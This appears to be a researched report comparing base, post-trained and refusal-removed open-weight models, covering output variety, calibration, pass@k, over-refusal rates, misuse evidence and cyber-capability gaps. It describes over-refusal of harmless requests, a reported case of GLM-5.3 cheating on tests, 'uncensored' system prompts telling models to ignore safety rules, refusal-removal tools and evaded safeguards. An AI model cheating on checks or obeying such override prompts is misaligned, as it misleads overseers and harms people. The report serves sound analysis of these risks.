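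The poetry test is closer to what people want from a base model. West and Potts had the base model and two instruct versions write four-line poems on four everyday topics, and people made 720 comparisons between pairs of poems. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, and an instruct model wrote the most pleasant one on all four. When people chose the poem they preferred, instruct models won three topics and the base model won one. But the base model's poems had a median preference rank of only 10.5 out of 15, so its typical poem was much less popular than its best. The test is small, with only five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests that a base model suits a writer who will read many drafts to find one unusual line, and not someone who wants a single good poem.

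*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured variety more broadly, using the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. The researchers took 16 answers to each prompt and estimated how many distinct answers they amounted to. The average fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished models, and for stories it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The finished models' answers often varied more in wording than the base model's, but they had much the same meaning as each other. The test may understate the base model's variety, because every model ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the base model's recommended setting is 1.0.

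GPT-4.1-mini preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. It is also post-trained, so it may be biased toward their style, but bias probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

The same experiment suggests that removing refusals would do little to restore variety. One line of Olmo models lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions written by only two other models. Another line, trained on broader data, lost 38% at that stage and a further 23% in preference training. Safety examples were a small share of the data for these stages, so most of the narrowing probably came from the other examples, and a model keeps what it learned from those when its refusals are removed.

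Repeated names in AI fiction are a more specific case. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Removing the model's refusals wouldn't change this habit.

Different companies' models also give similar answers. The main results of *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) cover 25 models, each given 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The answers were scored for similarity, with 1 meaning the same. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

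*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. In the re-analysis, 80.5% of 750 answers about time used a river, but that is also a very old human metaphor, and neither team had a usable set of human answers for comparison.

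### Getting variety back by prompting

A user who wants more varied answers may not need a base model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that post-training narrows a model partly because the people who rate its answers prefer familiar text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability than the other answer in the pair.

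If preference training rewards familiar text, the mathematics predicts a narrower model even when the answers are equally good. Among such answers,

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Here α measures how strongly raters prefer familiar text, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 2, these become 66%, 24% and 11%. If γ is 5, they become 92%, 7% and 1%, so the user nearly always gets the first joke.

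The remedy is to ask for several answers with their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". When a model is asked for one joke, its most likely answer can be one particular joke, but when it is asked for five, its most likely answer is a varied list. The table gives average variety scores out of 100 across the models tested.

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
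|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Much of the gain comes from simply asking for a list. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single answers, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as asking for all the answers, or somewhat worse.

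*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a variety score of 22.5 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base model. After preference training, the Tulu version scored 5.3 when asked for one answer at a time and about 15 when asked for five with probabilities. The second prompt therefore gave the post-trained model about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Accuracy on factual questions didn't fall, and models still refused 97.5% of harmful requests, compared with 98.2% for ordinary prompts. The basic version of the technique lowered writing quality slightly, though less in larger models.

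The benefit of other wording changes is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

Prompting works less well when the user needs a single unpredictable answer each time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes this difficulty. Its experiments included telling the model how uneven its earlier answers were and showing it 20 examples with the right mix. A program can work around the difficulty by asking the model for a list of answers and choosing one at random. Developers may eventually fix the problem in training, and *PRISM* (2026) proposes a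 method that lets users get varied answers from a post-trained model.

A prompt also leaves the Assistant's style largely in place. A novelist who wants her draft continued in the same voice still has a reason to use a base model, even if a list gives her enough plot ideas.

### Knowing when it might be wrong

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, about 70% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that are correct, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of each group:

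calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first group and zero in the second. The first group contains 60% of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

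OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 drew wide attention to the effect of post-training on calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the finding that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. More recent tests on open-weight models show the same effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared base and instruct versions of seven models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test.

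| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: calibration error | Instruct: accuracy | Instruct: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 27.9% | 0.02 | 29.8% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 49.4% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 32.1% | 0.04 | 32.8% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 43.6% | 0.06 | 43.1% | 0.45 |

Accuracy rose slightly in three of the seven pairs and fell slightly in four, but calibration got much worse in all seven. The larger Gemma instruct model was right less than half the time, yet its average confidence was about 96% if its calibration error all came from overconfidence.

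The base model's advantage depends on how it answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, even very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered at once but became underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. This matters because models now get many of their best results by reasoning step by step.

Some of the instruct models' overconfidence may come from the chat format, not only from the weights. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier tests had examined instruct models only in that format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. It also attributes overconfidence to tests that reward guessing by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

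Good calibration is most useful to someone whose software can read the model's probabilities. The moderator, for instance, could use a base model to label each message as a threat or not, have her software act on the labels with high probability, and check the rest herself. She would first need to test how reliable the probabilities are on the messages she moderates. Someone who only reads the model's written answers gains much less, because the probabilities don't appear in them. A modified model probably isn't better calibrated than its original, since it keeps nearly all of the training that made the original overconfident.

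### One try or many

Post-training usually makes a model better at solving a problem on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also lets it solve problems that the base model cannot solve at all.

They test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

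and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance on each of ten problems. A tuned model has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

| Tries per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 5 | 41% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 60% |

The tuned model is far better for someone who wants one answer. The base model does better once each model gets nine tries, because it has some chance of solving every problem, while the tuned model never solves the last four.

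Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On mathematics tests, they compared base models of 7 billion to 32 billion weights with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, where an automatic checker rewarded correct answers. The trained versions scored higher with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. In a separate training run, the model's success rate at one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while its score at 256 tries fell.

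With so many tries, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved on a test of school mathematics. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 it had solved, and the trained model did so on 23 of its 25. Luck therefore doesn't explain the base model's results on this test.

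Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods developers used at the time mostly made it easier to find solutions the base model could already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can add ability beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, a planned order of training problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. They used fairly small models and short training runs, so their experiments don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to the far larger models of late 2026.

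Their conclusion also doesn't apply to all post-training. When a model was trained on worked solutions from a stronger one, its scores rose however many tries it was given, so it had learned to solve problems that its base model couldn't. Many open instruct models learn this way, including Olmo 3's reasoning models. Someone who runs the base version of such a model may lose ability as well as reliability.

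It is also unclear what counts as ability. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) warns against drawing conclusions from tests of base models' reasoning. A base model may answer wrongly only because it is imitating a poor student. But a right answer that appears once in 500 tries helps only someone who can recognise it.

A programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests can pick out a correct answer from many attempts, and so can a mathematician with a proof checker, but most users can't. They can instead take the most common of many answers. On the school mathematics test, this raised the Olmo 3 base model's score from 56% with one answer to about 80% with sixteen. The finished reasoning model scored 93% with a single answer.

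None of this favours modified models, which keep the reinforcement learning along with the rest of their post-training.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

The main reason to use a modified model is that it refuses fewer requests. Some of the refusals it avoids are of harmless requests, but these have become rare on many ordinary subjects. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions in nine languages to four closed models. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's rate rose to 2% in Zulu, so speakers of some languages may still be refused more often than average.

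Refusals are more common when a harmless request sounds dangerous. The refusal rates already described for open-weight models, 4.7% for gpt-oss-20b and about 4% to 7% for a model with typical scores in Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, come from different sets of requests, so they can't be used to rank the models. But they suggest refusal rates of a few per cent rather than the constant obstruction Hartford described in 2023.

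Wrongful refusals remain a problem in some models. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept audio on harmless queries that sound harmful, and three Gemini models wrongly refused 48% to 56% of them on average. The test deliberately uses difficult cases, so these aren't everyday rates, but they show that a low rate of wrongful refusals in text may not carry over to other kinds of input.

On hosted services, many refusals come from the service's filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the two separately for Anthropic's Opus 5 on a difficult over-refusal test. The filter blocked 17.4% of the harmless requests and the model refused another 6.2%, so the filter caused nearly three-quarters of the over-refusals. Someone who switches from a hosted service to an "uncensored" model at home may therefore attribute an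 improvement to the lack of refusal training when it came from the lack of a filter.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how testers count refusals. Many testers look only for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Across all the requests in the same study, including harmful and disputed ones, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when a judge assessed the whole answer. The model often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, the method found too few refusals, 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because the model declined in a more conversational way.

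How much a user gains by removing refusals depends on what they ask for. Suppose one in ten of someone's requests sounds sensitive, and the model wrongly refuses 4.7% of those. A modified model would then answer about one more request in every 200. Rewording the request would often get an answer too, and so might switching to a different open-weight model.

The moderator, by contrast, wants the model to write threats and slurs. A typical test would label her requests unsafe, so it would count a refusal as correct and leave it out of the over-refusal rate. A model with typical scores in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments refuses about three-quarters or more of unsafe requests. If it refuses hers, a modified model could give her a test set she otherwise wouldn't have. Low over-refusal rates therefore show that most people have little to gain from removal, but they are weak evidence about people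 whose legitimate work looks harmful.

### What people lose with a base model

The largest disadvantage of using a base model is that it follows instructions less well. On a test of difficult requests from real users, Olmo 3's base model scored −2.0 and its finished instruct model scored 6.1. On two sets of news summaries, the base model's win rate was 26% to 48%, compared with 83% to 95% for the finished models.

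Leaving out only the first two steps of post-training also hurts performance. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept about 93% of the base model's variety, but followed only 49% of instructions with checkable requirements, such as a set length or layout, compared with 79% for the finished reasoning model. Their stories were no better than the base model's.

Unreliable formatting matters most to people who build applications. A program that expects a date in a fixed format may stop working if the model adds a stray sentence that a person could ignore. Yue and colleagues note that base models given no examples in the prompt often produce unformatted or nonsensical answers, but eventually produce well-formed ones with enough tries.

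Tool calls are even harder for a base model. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, such as the name of a calendar function and the date to look up, and other software carries it out. Olmo 3's instruct model trained on examples of these calls during supervised fine-tuning, whereas a base model has to infer the format from whatever examples are in its prompt.

Small error rates add up when an application makes several calls in a row. If each call has a 99% chance of being usable, ten in a row all work about 90% of the time, but at 95% per call that falls to about 60%. Software can prevent malformed calls by ruling out any token that would break the required format, but a correctly formatted call can still use the wrong function or date.

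An application builder who wants a base model's variety can have it write many rough suggestions, then use an instruct model to discard the incoherent ones and put the rest into a fixed format. This takes more compute and memory than running one model, and the instruct model may choose the blandest suggestions.

### What modification costs

A modified model should avoid most of these problems, because it still has the training that taught it to follow instructions, keep to a format and call tools. But altering a model's weights can affect more than its refusals.

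Andrew Arditi and colleagues checked for this in 2024, in the research behind tools like Weidmann's. Scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics hardly changed in most of the models they tested, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, consistently fell a little. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a truthful answer can include declining to go along with the question. The loss might therefore be greatest on the subjects where a confident false answer does the most harm.

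Those results may not hold for every modified model online, because people use different methods. Some retrain the model on new examples, which can change its style and knowledge as well as its refusals. Standard tests may also miss damage that matters to a particular user. A model that answers school mathematics questions as well as before could still make more mistakes in long conversations or chains of tool calls.

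Someone choosing a modified model for serious work should test it on their own tasks against the original at the same numerical precision, and against the newest unmodified models. Post-training has improved quickly, so a new unmodified model that occasionally refuses may still be more useful than an old modified one.

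## What modified models are used for

Nobody knows how many people run modified models, or what most of them ask for, because private use leaves no record with the developer. Researchers rely on evidence they can see from outside, such as models on public websites, software that uses those models, machines left open to the internet and reports of crime. They can't tell from a download what the person did with the model, and a model that answers a dangerous test question hasn't necessarily helped anyone commit a crime.

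### Counting models and downloads

The most recent count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The AI security company searched Hugging Face for repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms and also checked everything posted by 15 prolific publishers. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant, leaving 12,360 repositories. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models and 8,164 held compressed copies, an average of about 2.4 per original.

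The copies are spread very unevenly. One publisher's 192 models were copied about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each on average, and three accounts made 52% of all the copies. Compression makes a model easier to run at home, but the number of copies doesn't measure the number of users.

New originals appeared at a rate of about 89 a month until November 2025, and about 338 a month over the following four and a half months. A tool that automates the removal of refusal training came out that November, and people used it to make more than half of the new originals in early 2026. The number of publishers also rose, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The jump shows that modified models became easier to make, but not that more people wanted them. The number of applications programmers built on these models is better evidence of demand. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024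 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and the growth sped up months before the tool appeared.

Two earlier studies reached different totals because they counted different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, three-quarters of them compressed copies. The researchers mapped which models and datasets others came from, then trained a classifier to label each model based partly on related models. Their definition covers any model without adequate safeguards, so it includes ordinary base models. The most downloaded entry, with nearly 20 million downloads, is the base version of Mistral 7B, followed by two of Mistral's own instruct models. Seven ordinary models from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of all the downloads in the study.

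Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched by keyword for modified models and found 8,608 repositories with a total of 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. One ordinary Qwen instruct model had 38.4 million downloads at the time. The search terms included "roleplay", so the results may include models whose refusals nobody had tried to remove.

Download counts can also overstate or understate the number of people using a model. Someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again each time a new server starts, while a company can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and 837 of Sokhansanj's repositories had no download figure.

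### What people make and build

Publishers often state what a model is for. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions and tags of the 11,598 models in their study for words that indicate a purpose. Many models had more than one purpose.

| Stated purpose | Share of models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 30% |
| Sexual content | 21% |
| Adult stories | 20% |
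| Violent content | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 2% |

The researchers call all ten purposes malicious, but several include legitimate work. The security analyst might want a model listed under offensive cybersecurity, and the moderator might want one that writes insults. The table suggests that publishers expect far more demand for sex and fiction than for hacking, though it doesn't show what people do with the models they download.

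Applications show somewhat more directly what modified models are used for. 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that run on a modified model, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs 16%. Ninety-two applications were for adult role-play or stories, and nine were dedicated malware generators.

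10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. There was no harmless category, so even a program that summarises documents would count as ambiguous if it used a modified model.

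A language model sorted the applications in a single pass, and nobody compared its labels with a human's. The error rate is therefore unknown, and even a modest one could change the result. If the model caught every malicious application but also labelled 10% of the others as malicious, the true number would be about 274, or 17%. If it missed malicious applications with bland descriptions, the true number could be higher than 411.

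The keyword search may also distort the results. It finds people who advertise what they have made, including those who give a simple chatbot a sinister name to attract attention. It misses private code, and careful criminals have little reason to publish their tools. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the search missed some results for common Chinese and Japanese terms.

Human reviewers found a much smaller share of malicious applications. Two security professionals spent seven days reviewing 1,045 GitHub repositories for Lin and colleagues and identified 229 applications that used models from the study's list. They judged 14 (6%) malicious. Eleven of these were for adult role-play and three for adult stories, so none was mainly a hacking tool. The gap between 6% and 25% shows how much the share depends on who decides what counts as malicious. It doesn't measure GPT-5's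 errors, because the two teams searched at different times, for different models and with different definitions.

Most of the applications in the 10a Labs study probably have few users. They averaged about seven stars each on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. More than a third of the roughly 11,600 stars went to 109 applications built on one publisher's models.

Commercial websites may reach more people, though their users aren't running a model privately. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on models from their list. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most of the 52 also let users choose ordinary or closed models.

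### Whether modified models answer unsafe requests

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, covering subjects such as election disinformation, criminal instructions and ways to evade regulation. GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied at least partly, and its judgements matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

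These figures compare averages for two groups of models rather than each modified model with its original, so part of the difference could come from which models were chosen. One unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39% of requests, while the other four complied with 18% or fewer. Lin and colleagues compared modified models directly with their originals, using 55 harmful requests.

| Comparison | Modified | Unmodified |
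|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj: 20 modified models and five others | 80.0% | 19.2% |
| Lin and colleagues: retrained models and their originals | 77.6% | 20.6% |
| Lin and colleagues: models altered without retraining and their originals | 68.0% | 12.5% |

Modification greatly increased compliance in all the tests, even though they used different requests and ways of scoring. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, which is less reliable than judging the whole answer.

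Modified models still failed to comply with about a fifth of Sokhansanj's requests, and 3% of their answers were errors or nonsense. Size made no consistent difference, and one model with about 14 billion weights complied more often than many larger ones. Compliance rose least for requests involving bias. For harmful instructions, such as writing a script for a scam, it rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

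Compliance shows only that a model attempted a request. The malware it writes may not work, or the information it gives may be something anyone could find in a library. Some of Sokhansanj's requests also tested Chinese rules on matters such as social stability, so answering them wouldn't count as harmful everywhere. The tests show which requests modified models will attempt, but not how often people make them.

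### Machines left open to the internet

Some people who run models on their own machines accidentally or deliberately let strangers connect to them, which gives researchers a rare view of private setups. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne and Censys, which scans the internet, found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days, all running one popular program for local inference. By default, the program accepts connections only from its own machine, so the owners must have changed that setting. More than a third of the machines appeared only once, while 13% produced about three-quarters of the observations.

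Researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models observed, although some of the prompts they couldn't read may also have been harmful. The possible harms included hacking, harassment, scams, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

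SentinelLABS also found at least 201 machines, about one in 900, with standard "uncensored" system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number may be higher, because the researchers counted only prompts they could see. A prompt like this doesn't turn an instruct model into a modified one. The Reuters story separately reports hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed a model's safeguards.

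A system prompt shows how an owner set up a model, but it doesn't record what people later asked the model. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads SentinelOne's intelligence and security research, told Reuters that people were using this computing power for many purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". The published figures don't measure how much of the use was criminal.

These machines may also be a poor guide to private use in general, because the scan would miss people like a novelist who runs a model on her laptop and has no reason to open it to the internet. Exposing a machine also creates a risk, because a stranger can use it to write spam or scam messages while its owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the machines listed tool calling among their models' capabilities, which might give a stranger access to other software or private files.

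### Crime and abuse

Direct reports of misuse are mostly anecdotes. NPR collected several for a story published by Michigan Public, including one from the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremists. Someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the type and amount of explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The claim may be true, but people in such chat rooms have reasons to boast, and NPR reported no attack or arrest. It is also unclear whether the AI's answers were correct or whether an ordinary model would have refused to give them.

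NPR also reported that several people on X said they had used modified models to generate pornography. In another of its examples, a cybercrime forum user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a tool for removing them. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on three underground forums that mentioned models from their list. Twenty promoted applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build one. These posts are good evidence that criminals are interested in such models, but they don't show that any particular fraud or break-in succeeded because of one.

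None of these studies and reports identifies a conviction in which a modified language model was proven to have played a part. The closest court cases involve image generators. The US Department of Justice describes the conviction of an Ohio man who used a text-to-image program to make photorealistic depictions of child sexual abuse and also possessed videos of real children being abused. Sussex Police reported a similar case in England, where officers found text-to-image software. The offender received a suspended prison sentence for offences that included distributing an AI-generated image.

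Child-protection organisations also mostly count images and videos. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) records 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that its analysts judged to show realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. The foundation describes this as a relatively small proportion of all the reports it handles. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) says the total was 14% higher than the year before. The foundation's researchers also read offenders' discussions. Police Professional's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* describes how offenders predicted that an "uncensored" AI agent would one day make whole films from a single prompt.

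*A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which Rebecca Portnoff, an expert on AI and child safety, says that offenders use more than 500 open models to make abuse material, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. Reports of AI-generated abuse material to the main American clearing house rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 1.5 million in 2025. Neither figure separates language models from image generators, and the second also includes material from closed models. Portnoff says there is "almost no way to have oversight" of a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately.

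The clearest documented link between modified language models and child abuse content comes from a commercial role-play website that Lin and colleagues studied. The site had more than 14,000 active users and ran at least two modified models under names that hid their origin. Hackers had stolen data that revealed prompts describing child sexual abuse. The company prohibited such prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users reworded theirs to get around the rules.

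This abuse became known because the website stored what its users wrote. The man who broke into at least 14 companies also used hosted models, whose developers could examine his sessions. Well-documented cases are therefore likely to involve hosted services even if people misuse private models just as often. A model running at home may leave files or saved conversations on its owner's disk, but the police will find them only if they already have a reason to search the disk.

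## How much the missing safeguards add to deliberate harm

People who misuse a model they run privately rarely leave evidence, so researchers mostly estimate the danger from tests. The newest results are in cybersecurity, partly because testers can safely let a model attack a network built for the test and see how far it gets.

### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

For its July 2026 analysis, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Eighteen tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 needed one to three years of experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

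The institute also let models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even then. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from its short tasks because it has far fewer networks to test on. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's network.

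Across the tests, open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper, which helps an attacker who expects most attempts to fail. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In the other pairing, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the model's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6. But a model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. ExploitBench, one of the agency's tests, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model has to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Mythos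 Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, scored 57.2%.

A joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July showed the same difference. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average and finished it once in ten tries. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged step 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

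Later estimates cover stronger models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security measures than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while openly available models had become more capable.

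| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July, several cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
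| AISI, December, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 4 months, or 5 until the weights came out |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap widened between July and October. Open models seem to be closer on general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

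These gaps are differences in what the models can do, not in what the public can get from them. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't hide their abilities, and criminals can't get that version. For someone no American company would approve for such access, the best open-weight model may therefore be the most useful one available, even though it is months behind.

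### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained in controlled environments to find software flaws. According to Axios, the company reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only those two scored higher. Z.ai also said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

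Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. According to the article, Z.ai said it had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, but only the training comes with the weights.

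Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's own test, in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (about 14%), a difference that chance could easily produce. GLM-5.3's safeguards failed in 64% to 100% of the simulated attacks on them.

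An attacker needs only one exploit that works. If each attempt had a 12% chance of working, independent of the others, ten attempts would give about a 72% chance of at least one success. But a model may break some programs repeatedly and others never, so extra attempts on a hard target could help much less.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the result about safeguards supports Anthropic's policy campaign and makes its products look better. The result about ability is less convenient for Anthropic, which sells access to models, because it means a free model can nearly match one that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders.

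Testers that don't sell models also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged it more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The security-testing company Irregular ran it through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them, completed three at least once and never completed the other ten. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

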